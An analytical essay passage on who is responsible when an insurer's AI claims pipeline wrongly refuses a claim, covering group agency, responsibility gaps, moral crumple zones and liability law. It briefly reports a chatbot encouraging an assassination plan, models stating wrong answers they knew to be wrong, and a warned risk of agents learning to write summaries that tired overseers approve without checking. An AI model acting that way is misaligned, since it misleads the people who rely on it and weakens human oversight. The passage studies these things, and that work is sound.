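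The handler must also be able to recognise a wrong refusal. Naumov and Tao illustrate this with a man who draws a straw without knowing which is short. He could have picked the other straw, but holding him responsible for the result would be unfair because he did not know which choice would prevent it. A handler who receives a file without the policy amendment is in much the same position.

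## Can the organisation, or the AI itself, be the responsible party?

When an insurer refuses a valid claim, the customer will usually blame the insurer, not the manager who set the two-flag rule. Some philosophers think the customer may be literally right, because an organisation can deserve blame even when the people in it deserve little or none. Others think blaming a company is only a loose way of blaming people. If the decision was made by a machine that learns, it is also possible that nobody could have foreseen or controlled what it did, in which case nobody is responsible unless the machine itself can be.

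### How a company could deserve blame

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank after leaving Zeebrugge in Belgium, and almost 200 people died. List (2019) recounts in *Group Responsibility* that an inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the operating company, which one commentator called "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. If only individuals can be responsible, then nobody was to blame for the rest of the harm, just as nobody would have been if a storm had sunk the ship.

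The philosopher Peter French argued in 1984 that some organisations can bear such blame themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* lists three features he looked for: procedures for choosing actions rationally, standards of conduct stricter than those of the wider community, and defined roles that give people particular powers. French called this a company's internal decision structure. Unlike a crowd at a bus stop, the insurer has a board that can approve or reject the pipeline, rules on how staff must treat claims, and a manager who can set the number of flags.

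French also pointed out that some statements can be true only of groups. For example, only a team can lose a football match, however badly one of its players performs. Similarly, only the insurer can refuse a claim under its policy. A handler who sent the same refusal letter after leaving the company would not have refused the claim. David Cooper, who had defended collective blame in 1968, added that a group can survive a complete change of members. The insurer could therefore still be to blame for the pipeline after everyone who designed it had left.

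Virginia Held went further in 1970 and argued that even strangers can be responsible as a group. Suppose several strangers watch an attack that they could stop only by acting together. Held would blame this random collection of people for "failing to transform itself into an organized group". Stanley Bates replied that people who face the same emergency and can talk to one another are hardly a random collection.

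Held's argument might apply to the companies behind the pipeline. Suppose the insurer and the developers of its models each had one piece of evidence that all the models misread the same clause, and they could have discovered this only by combining their evidence. They might then share responsibility for never arranging to do so. But Held's strangers could all see the victim, while none of these companies knew there was a problem to discuss, which makes it much harder to blame them for not organising.

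### Pettit and List on group agents

Philip Pettit developed French's idea in 2007, and he and Christian List extended it in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both, a definition that even a thermostat barely meets. An agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can also judge whether its choices are right, act on those judgments, get the information relevant to them, and control what it chooses.

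The insurer plausibly meets these conditions. Its board can ask whether it is fair to send refusals that nobody has read, order a count of the errors, and change the practice. The pipeline alone does not meet them, although it processes information and produces decisions. It can stop a refusal that the models flag as wrong, but it cannot reconsider whether to require two flags.

List bases his argument that group agents are real on how scientists explain behaviour. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them. List argues that if science cannot do without such a description, we have some reason to believe it is true, though other evidence could outweigh that reason. An individualist can reply that economists describe firms this way because they cannot track thousands of employees, which shows only that the description is convenient. List's argument probably makes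 French's view respectable, but it is unlikely to convince anyone who thinks that blame requires a mind.

List also warns that we can't conclude that a group is responsible for a great harm just because we dislike the idea that nobody is. He imagines a crowd crush caused by an unforeseeable meeting of pedestrians, with no fault by the police, the local government or anybody in the crowd. It would be a mistake to invent a responsible group just to have someone to blame.

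### A vote that most of the judges would reject

Pettit and List's best-known reason for distinguishing a group's view from its members' views comes from voting. One example is the committee that approved a pipeline all three of its managers opposed. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* takes another from legal scholars' work on courts, in which a court must grant a retrial if either of two things went wrong at the trial. This example is closer to how an insurer might combine its judges' verdicts.

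Suppose that a refusal is wrong if the task agent either misread the policy or ignored evidence in the file, and that the three judges answer as follows.

| | Did it misread the policy? | Did it ignore evidence? | Should the refusal be stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge's answers are consistent. Two of the three judges want to stop the refusal, so it stops if the insurer counts final verdicts. If the insurer counts the answers to each question separately, the refusal goes out, because no majority finds either fault.

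Counting question by question makes some sense, because staff who have to correct a decision need to know what is wrong with it, and a fault that only one judge reports may be a false alarm. But the rule can let more wrong decisions through. Suppose that a judge that catches an error describes it in one of two ways, with equal probability, and that the judges stop a decision only if two of them describe the error in the same way. Half of the decisions in which exactly two judges catch the error would then get through. If the models err independently, the judges would pass 592 wrong decisions a month instead of 208, and about 178 would go out instead of 62.

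In both the court and the pipeline, the outcome depends on the counting rule as well as the votes. Pettit and List conclude that a group that wants to be consistent must sometimes adopt a view its members do not hold. A court can do this deliberately, because its members can notice the conflict and discuss which procedure to follow. The insurer's judges never see one another's answers, and only its staff can change the rule. The table therefore supports attributing the result to the insurer, but not treating the three models as a group with a mind of its own.

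It doesn't defeat the individualist either. The refusal contradicts what most of the judges concluded, but somebody at the insurer decided how to count their verdicts.

### The case against blaming groups

Many individualists deny that groups can think. The sociologist Max Weber argued that a group, unlike its members, cannot form the intentions that an action requires. Anthony Quinton thought that statements about a group's beliefs are metaphors for what its members believe. R. S. Downie argued that a collective does not make moral choices and so cannot have moral faults.

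H. D. Lewis also had a moral objection. Writing in 1948, when people were debating whether all Germans shared the guilt for Nazi crimes, he called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it blamed people for what others had done. This is a good reason not to blame a claims handler for her director's decision. French and List would not blame her either, since they hold that the organisation can be to blame without each member being to blame. Held had made the same distinction. For her, an organised group is more than a list of its members because it includes the method by which they decide.

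Thompson's objection is more practical. Some people prefer to blame only the organisation because it can pay compensation and because this avoids treating individuals unfairly, but Thompson replies that individuals will suffer many of the consequences anyway. If a regulator fines the insurer, staff may lose bonuses and shareholders may lose money. Blaming only the organisation also means that its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, so a manager who never tested her rule would be in the same position as a reviewer who never saw the claim.

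Collectivists can accept most of this. French held that blaming a group does not settle whether its members are also to blame. List says that individuals can be responsible for carrying out the group's decisions, authorising them, or designing the organisation, provided they acted knowingly and voluntarily. At the insurer, these individuals might be the handler who enforces a refusal after a complaint, the director who approved the pipeline, and the manager who designed its rules. Their shares of responsibility need not add up to the insurer's.

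The objection that other people bear the burden is harder to answer. Punishing a person can also harm innocent people, such as a prisoner's children, but the prisoner suffers too. When a company is fined, other people always end up paying. List mentions another penalty, restricting what the company may do. If a regulator barred the insurer from sending automated refusals for a year, the burden would still fall on people, but the ban would at least stop the harmful practice.

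Thompson accepts holding organisations responsible but objects to stopping there. He and List would both ask what the manager knew, and both could make the insurer pay. They disagree mainly about any harm still unaccounted for once every individual has received a fair share of blame. Thompson treats it as a reason to redesign the organisation and name people to oversee the new design. List thinks the organisation itself may also deserve blame for it.

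### When nobody could foresee what the machine would do

Both sides of this debate assume that some person or group had enough control to be responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this assumption can fail for machines that learn. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the result. A person whose candle burns down the house is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

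A learning machine does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The delay makes the executive miss a meeting and causes a large financial loss. The operator gave no such instruction. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also cannot remove all such errors, since the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias uses the term *responsibility gap* for cases in which nobody had enough control to be responsible. He thinks society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

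In the problem of many hands, several people each had some control over the outcome, whereas Matthias's responsibility gap arises when nobody had enough control to be held responsible. That could happen even with one programmer, one user and one machine. Better records might show who set the two-flag rule, but they could not close Matthias's gap.

His argument has three weak points when applied to the insurer. One is his standard of foresight. He rejects the reply that people can predict a machine's errors statistically, because a statistic does not guarantee that no error will occur. But a food company that knows one tin in 10,000 is contaminated cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know which one. The insurer is in the same position with its 62 or so wrong decisions a month. Matthias accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its product without proper warnings,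 but he treats this as a different point, whereas for the insurer it is close to the main one.

Matthias also dismisses human checking too quickly for this case. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he writes, nobody would need the machine. That may be true of a remote clinic, but the insurer already employs claims handlers and chooses to have them read only 1% of decisions. Matthias also counts supervision as impossible when the obstacle is "for economic reasons". For an insurer, that often means supervision is possible but costs more than the insurer wants to pay.

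Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. If the insurer's models stay fixed after training, its staff can test the same models that will later judge the claims. They still cannot predict every verdict because, as Matthias also emphasises, nobody can read a neural network's behaviour directly from its internal settings. But they have far more control than the owner of a lift whose behaviour changes every day.

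### Denying the gap, or agreeing to fill it

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. The second claim is easier to accept if the gap concerns only blame, since the insurer would still owe the customer the money. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) questions whether responsibility gaps arise because AI systems are agents, and notes that it has been hard to say how gaps in AI differ from those in other fields.

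Another way to deny the gap is to say that AI harms have too many responsible people, not too few. This fits the flagged refusal well, because the manager, the director and whoever chose the models could all have changed the outcome. It would fit less well if all of them had tested carefully and the models had failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

Someone could agree beforehand to answer for the system in such cases. *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (Da Silva, 2022) describes List's proposal that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it capable of acting morally or an agreement transfers liability for its actions to someone else. Da Silva disputes that requirement.

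An agreement of this kind can fill only part of the gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, the last of which is close to the forward-looking sense. If a director signs a promise to answer for every refusal, the customer has someone who must explain the decision and arrange payment. The director also has a reason to check the pipeline before signing. But a signature cannot make her blameworthy for an error she could not have foreseen or prevented. If she signed without the authority or information to do the job, she would be to blame for signing, not for the machine's error.

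### Could a model deserve the blame?

List's *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021) tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might be responsible agents under certain conditions. If a company can be responsible without a human body or brain, it would be arbitrary to rule out a machine just because it lacks them. The test is whether the machine meets the conditions for responsibility.

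A present-day judge model would do poorly on those conditions. It can write that a refusal is unfair, which looks like a moral judgment, but it is less clear that such judgments reliably guide what it does. Shehata and Li found that models often worked out the right answer and then gave a wrong one. The judge has only the information the insurer puts in the file, so if a policy amendment is missing, it has the same excuse as a person would. It also has little control, because it can only approve or flag, and a single flag may achieve nothing. A task agent that can search the insurer's records and ask the customer questions has more information and more choices. That makes it a stronger candidate for responsibility, but it still has to be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

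In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers whether an AI agent should itself be responsible for a crime and finds the idea unsatisfying on practical grounds. One case in the article shows the idea's appeal. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he intended to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a person who had encouraged him like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but under current law software has no guilty mind. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for Chail's crime but reached no conclusion about whether the chatbot was culpable.

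It is also unclear what blaming a model would achieve. A company that is blamed can lose money or its permission to operate. The insurer can retrain a judge or stop using it, but it can do so without blaming the judge, just as it would repair or replace a faulty smoke alarm.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that blaming a model overlooks where its judgment came from. People wrote the text it learned from, ranked its answers, drafted its principles and chose the thresholds it had to meet. Singhal borrows an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described a speed bump as an engineer's instruction to slow down that keeps working after the engineer has left. Singhal accepts that a model can act without direct human control, but argues that only people and institutions can be held to account for what it does.

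Singhal recognises that the comparison with a speed bump has a limit. An engineer knows what a speed bump will do, but training can produce behaviour that none of the contributors expected. Someone whose old online comment ended up in the training data is hardly responsible for a refused insurance claim. Tracing a model's judgment back to everybody who shaped it would greatly enlarge the problem of many hands. Singhal would instead hold people responsible according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. This sensibly excludes the commenter and points to the model's developer and the insurer, but Matthias's responsibility gap remains if nobody had enough of all three.

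Philosophers are also asking whether AI systems could be members of group agents, such as organisations, and how their presence might affect the group's responsibility. PhilEvents' *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* announced a workshop on these questions. The agenda in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) lists a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AI can be blameworthy.

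In earlier work, List compares the members of a group agent to the parts of a person's brain. Even if some agent did the work of a person's cerebellum, which helps control movement, the person's actions would still be their own. This comparison suggests that the refusal would be the insurer's act even if the judge models were agents, so the insurer could not escape blame by proving that they were.

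### What each position implies for the refused claim

The answers depend on how the refusal got past the checks. The table compares a refusal that one judge flagged with one that every model approved because they all shared a misreading that no reasonable test would have revealed.

| Position | One judge flagged the refusal | Every model misread the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Only people can deserve blame | The manager, if she should have known what her rule let through | Nobody for the misreading |
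| The organisation can deserve blame too | The insurer, and perhaps the manager | Nobody for the misreading, if the insurer took reasonable care |
| Matthias's gap | People are responsible for the rule, but perhaps not for the models' errors | Nobody for the misreading |
| Someone agreed to answer for the system | That person must explain and arrange payment, and the manager may still be to blame | That person must explain and arrange payment, without being to blame |
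| A model can deserve blame | The models that missed the error, if they meet List's conditions | The same models, unless the file gave them no way to know better |

Even in the second case, people at the insurer decided to send out refusals that nobody had read. If that was unreasonable, an individualist can blame whoever approved the practice, and a collectivist can blame the insurer as well.

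## Does the human reviewer take the blame without having the control?

No reviewer saw the refused claim, so no reviewer can be to blame for it. Suppose the insurer responds to the complaint by having people read far more refusals before sending them. The next time it refuses a valid claim, a reviewer may have approved the refusal, and blaming that person will be easier than explaining the two-flag rule. That would be unfair if the reviewer had 90 seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to understand, but fair if they had all afternoon and never opened it.

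### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who supervises an automated system and takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

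One of her two main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

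The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, when he should have pushed it down. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose. Elish also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

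The term fits Three Mile Island better than Flight 447. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had little control. She replies that the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes and had little practice flying by hand. That is a good reason to blame their trainers too, but it only partly excuses the pilots.

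Operators do not always take the blame. The technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiation machine largely escaped it, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The overdoses also became public almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a well-publicised accident. Her evidence is press coverage of a few famous cases, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. Singhal describes the reverse, in which people say that a model "went rogue" and blame it instead of the people behind it, and an insurer could blame either its human reviewer or its model.

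### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A single operator sat at the wheel to supervise the automated driving system. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and to rely on the operator instead.

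She was looking down. Her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, but she told investigators that she had put her phone away and was checking the car's tablet. She looked up about a second before impact and started steering 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, though it does not assign blame or legal fault. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. In a test at the same spot and hour, a police officer in the driver's seat could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, nearly ten seconds at 45 miles per hour. That is a large margin, even though the officer knew to look for the colleague.

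The findings against Uber are also serious. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the operator and removed a safeguard. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving, because the two could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

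Cameras filmed the operators, and although managers rarely watched the footage, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. So Uber had good reason to expect this kind of lapse, even if it had no reason to suspect this operator. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for letting companies test such cars without first submitting a safety plan for approval.

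Prosecutors charged only the operator. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and received three years' probation.

The Uber operator is only partly a moral crumple zone. She had a clear view, working brakes and probably enough time to react, and she was streaming a show, which is worse than letting her mind wander. But the NTSB calls long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who supervise a machine that seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. A company that gives many people this job, leaves each of them alone and hardly checks on them should expect some to stop watching. After the crash, Uber put a second person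 back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. It could certainly have kept the second person before the crash, since it had employed one the year before.

Her fault does not reduce Uber's. Elish's term still describes the outcome of the criminal case, in which only the person nearest the machine was charged.

### What jurors make of a doctor who overrules an AI

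Several experiments have tested whether people judge someone differently because a machine was involved. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants judged fatal crashes of cars that a person and a machine drove together. When only the person or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that made it. When both made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less.

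Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors and read about two lawsuits against a radiologist, one of them over missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also read the scan and what it had found. In the bleeding case, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

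The radiologist missed the same bleeding in every version. Jurors may still have had a sensible reason to judge the versions differently, because a doctor who sees a warning has an extra reason to look again. That reason is stronger when the warnings are more often right. Bernstein suspects that people think AI "gets everything perfect", and telling jurors about its errors did make them more lenient towards the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

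The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning and left a patient with brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it both before and after. The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleeding both times, so better results do not explain the greater sympathy. Participants may have taken an opinion formed without the AI as a sign of care, though the study did not test their reasons.

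How the results apply to the insurer depends on what its reviewer saw. A reviewer who approves a refusal that every model approved resembles the radiologist whose AI missed the bleeding, whom jurors treated no more harshly than one who worked without AI. A reviewer who approves a refusal despite a correct flag can expect much harsher treatment. Forming an opinion before seeing the flag might help, but AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, says nobody knows whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI also misses the problem.

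People who expect this treatment have a reason to agree with the machine. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result. A claims reviewer with the same worry would hold every flagged refusal and let the rest through, including almost all the errors in the models' shared blind spot.

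People can also be penalised for disagreeing with an AI when they follow ordinary practice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an American experiment with 2,000 adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants judged a doctor whose cancer patient suffered harm after chemotherapy. In two of the four versions, the doctor gave the standard dose. In one of these, the AI had recommended that dose, and in the other, the doctor had overruled the AI's recommendation of something else.

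On a scale from 1 to 7, the 1,202 Americans rated the standard dose 5.45 for reasonableness when the AI recommended it and 5.03 when it did not. Among 1,358 members of the German public, the ratings were 5.24 and 4.94. The 248 German doctors gave 6.03 and 5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect is modest, since even the lower ratings are above the middle of the scale. None of these medical experiments included questions about the hospital or the AI's developer, so they show how AI changes the blame a doctor receives but not how people would divide blame among everyone involved.

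### Does requiring human review protect the system?

In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because promising human oversight makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable to adopt and shifts responsibility from the agency and its suppliers to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

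The insurer could easily misuse human review in this way. With a 1% sample, it could truthfully tell a regulator that "trained staff review our automated decisions", and a reader would probably not guess that 99% of refusals go unread. But Green's argument about legitimacy requires that the insurer would have rejected the pipeline if it could not have made this claim, which is hard to know. Imperfect reviewers can also be useful. Green's demand for evidence is stronger, because it applies whether or not anyone is using oversight as cover.

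*The Human Oversight Fallacy* makes a related criticism of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The paper accepts that oversight is necessary but argues that the Act makes doubtful assumptions about how well people can judge and what they can know.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI makes people worse at it. An agent produces more than a reviewer can read, so the reviewer approves one request after another and stops paying close attention. She also does less of the underlying work herself and loses the skill needed to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators are least prepared to take over in the rare cases when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good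 work, they may train agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

They present this last step as a risk and do not report observing it. The evidence for the rest comes from older research on automation, studies of people using AI, and programmers' own accounts of how dull the job is. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as it works. That reply is weaker for the insurer, because a claims reviewer reads one finished decision at a time. The loss of skill is a greater concern, because reviewers who never decide a claim from the beginning may forget how.

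Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI. They would also drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the reviewer's role. They also propose tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. A reviewer blamed on the basis of this data might reasonably feel that the insurer had collected it to blame them.

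In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to discuss checking an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, they argue that approval prompts and pause buttons work only if people can recognise a mistake and intervene before its consequences spread. This is harder with an agent that deletes files than with a refusal letter. The insurer can hold a letter until someone has read the case file, so if its reviewers have too little time, that is the insurer's choice.

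### Separating the scapegoat from the careless reviewer

None of this excuses a reviewer who has the whole file, enough time and the power to stop a refusal, but approves it without looking. People who supervise reliable machines tend to become complacent, but they can resist this, as Cymek's participants did when they expected individual feedback. The customer also depends on the reviewer to read the file. Even if a manager is at fault for the two-flag rule, it isn't acceptable for the reviewer to ignore the job.

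A reasonable test is whether a careful colleague would probably have caught the error with the same file, the same time and the same power to act. That power is weaker if every refusal the reviewer holds reduces her bonus, so the imagined colleague must face the same loss. The reviewer bears some responsibility if the colleague would have caught the error. If the colleague would probably have missed it too, blaming the reviewer makes her a moral crumple zone, and the insurer should look at whoever set the conditions she worked under.

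By this test, the operators at Three Mile Island deserve little blame, because careful colleagues with the same gauges could easily have made the same mistake. The operator in Tempe was at fault, because a colleague who was watching the road would probably have braked.

The test has two difficulties. First, careful people miss things too, so a single miss proves little and the insurer needs to know how the reviewer usually works. Second, if everyone in the department skims, a careless reviewer will look normal, so the insurer should also find out what its reviewers catch when they have as much time as they want.

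### Three hundred decisions a day

Suppose the insurer raises its sample until one reviewer is reading 300 decisions a day. In seven and a half working hours, she has 90 seconds for each. If it takes ten minutes to compare a claim properly with the policy, she can check only 45 a day, so whoever set the quota has in effect decided that the other 255 will get no more than a glance.

If the models err independently, a wrong decision reaches the human reviewer about once a week. If they share the 10% blind spot, about two reach her every three days. Whether she is to blame for approving one depends on how hard it would have been to notice the error.

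| What was wrong | Would a careful colleague have caught it? | Who is at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The file lacked an amendment to the policy | No, even with unlimited time | Whoever decided what went into the file, if they should have noticed the gap |
| Two clauses conflicted, and comparing them took ten minutes | Probably not in 90 seconds | Whoever set the quota |
| The letter cited a flood exclusion, but the claim was for theft | Yes, in well under 90 seconds | The reviewer, if she did not read the letter |
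| A judge's flag on the screen named the misread clause | Probably, by checking that clause | The reviewer, and also the manager if holding a refusal counted against her |

The second case is the most likely to produce a scapegoat, because the log will record her approval of the refusal but not her lack of time to check it. She is still to blame for making a false statement if she signed that she had fully checked 300 files, knowing she could check only 45. That is a smaller fault than causing the refusal, and smaller still if she would have lost her job for not signing. If she told her manager that the quota was impossible and the manager kept it, the manager can't later claim to have relied on her signature.

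If the insurer plants known wrong refusals to keep its reviewers alert, it can also use them to measure how many errors reviewers miss because of the quota. Suppose each reviewer's files contain 40 planted refusals. Reviewers with unlimited time find 32 on average, and reviewers who read 300 decisions a day find 12. If this reviewer finds 11, she is doing about as well as can be expected at that pace, and the quota accounts for the 20 or so more she would have found with unlimited time. If she finds two, bad luck is very unlikely to be the reason, and her manager has good reason to ask how she uses the 90 seconds she has for each decision.

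## Whom does the law hold liable?

A customer whose claim was wrongly refused usually does not have to prove that the manager, the reviewer or anyone else was at fault. The policy is a contract, and if it covers her loss, the insurer must pay. She cannot sue the models because, as Krook notes, AI has no legal personality. The law becomes more complicated when a refusal causes further harm to which several companies contributed.

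Suppose the claim was for €8,000 to repair a storm-damaged roof. The customer could not afford the repair without the payout, and rain did another €30,000 of damage to the rooms below before the insurer admitted its mistake. Countries differ on whether she could recover the €30,000, and on whether she could sue the insurer's suppliers, with whom she has no contract. We assume here that she can do both.

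### Dividing €30,000 among three companies

A court finds that three companies were careless. The insurer adopted the two-flag rule without testing it. The developer of the two judges that approved the refusal knew they often misread such clauses and did not warn its customers. A contractor had scanned the policy so badly that the clause was hard to read. The court attributes 60% of the fault to the insurer, 30% to the developer and 10% to the contractor.

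Under *joint and several liability*, the customer can demand the full €30,000 from any one of the three companies, though she cannot collect more than €30,000 in total. Whoever pays her can then recover the others' shares from them, which is called *contribution*. Under *proportionate liability*, each company owes her only its own share. If all three can pay, each company's final share is the same under both rules. The results differ if one cannot pay, as the table shows for a bankrupt developer.

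| Situation | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Contractor pays | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay, under either rule | €18,000 | €9,000 | €3,000 | €30,000 |
| Developer bankrupt, proportionate liability | €18,000 | €0 | €3,000 | €21,000 |
| Developer bankrupt, joint and several liability, insurer absorbs the missing share | €27,000 | €0 | €3,000 | €30,000 |
| Developer bankrupt, joint and several liability, the other two split the missing share 6 to 1 | €25,714 | €0 | €4,286 | €30,000 |

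Proportionate liability leaves the customer with the problem of many hands. She has to find and sue every contributor, and she bears the loss if one has no money. The insurer also has a reason to name more contributors, because its own share may fall if it persuades the court that a fourth company, now defunct, is partly to blame. The customer would then receive less.

Joint and several liability shifts this burden to the defendants. The insurer can still argue that others were at fault, but only to recover money from them after it has paid her. However, a contractor with a tenth of the fault could have to pay the whole €30,000 if the other two went bankrupt. Many American states restrict the rule for this reason, for example by applying it only to defendants who bear at least half of the fault.

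Courts assign percentages of fault without a formula, usually by weighing how careless each party was and how much its carelessness contributed to the harm. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility would not help much, because the two-flag rule and each approving judge have the same degree. The court would still have to compare the failure to test the rule with the failure to disclose the flaw.

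### The manager and her employer

An employer is generally liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. The insurer's 60% therefore includes the fault of the manager who set the two-flag rule, and the customer does not have to sue her. Often the customer does not have to prove which employee was careless, only that someone at the insurer was. Some legal systems let an employer recover the money from the employee, but employers seldom try. Civil claims are therefore less likely than criminal charges to make an employee a moral crumple zone.

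An employer's liability helps the customer less when no employee was careless. A judge model is not an employee, and companies are generally not liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. If the insurer's staff tested the models properly but every model misread the clause, the customer would still receive her €8,000 under the policy. Her claim for the rain damage would be weaker, unless her country's contract law also covers the consequences of late payment.

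Some legal scholars, including Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis (both cited by Gardhouse and colleagues), would fill this gap by treating algorithms like employees. In one version, a court would hold the insurer liable for the model's mistake if a human claims handler who misread the clause in the same way would have been careless. That would stop insurers from escaping liability merely by replacing claims handlers with software, but courts would need a standard for deciding which of a model's mistakes were unreasonable.

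### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties before anything goes wrong and relies on public authorities to enforce them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act gives individuals no right to sue, though they may be able to sue under other laws. A fine under the Act would not pay for the customer's ceiling, but a national court might treat a breach of the Act as evidence that the insurer was careless.

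Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for use in eight listed areas. The entry on private insurance covers assessing risks and setting prices for life and health policies. A pipeline that decides claims for storm damage is probably not on the list, so the rules on human oversight may not apply to the refused claim. They would apply if the insurer used the same design to price health policies.

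The Act divides the main duties between two roles. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. An insurer that assembled its pipeline from other companies' models would probably be both. If it bought the finished pipeline, the seller would be the provider.

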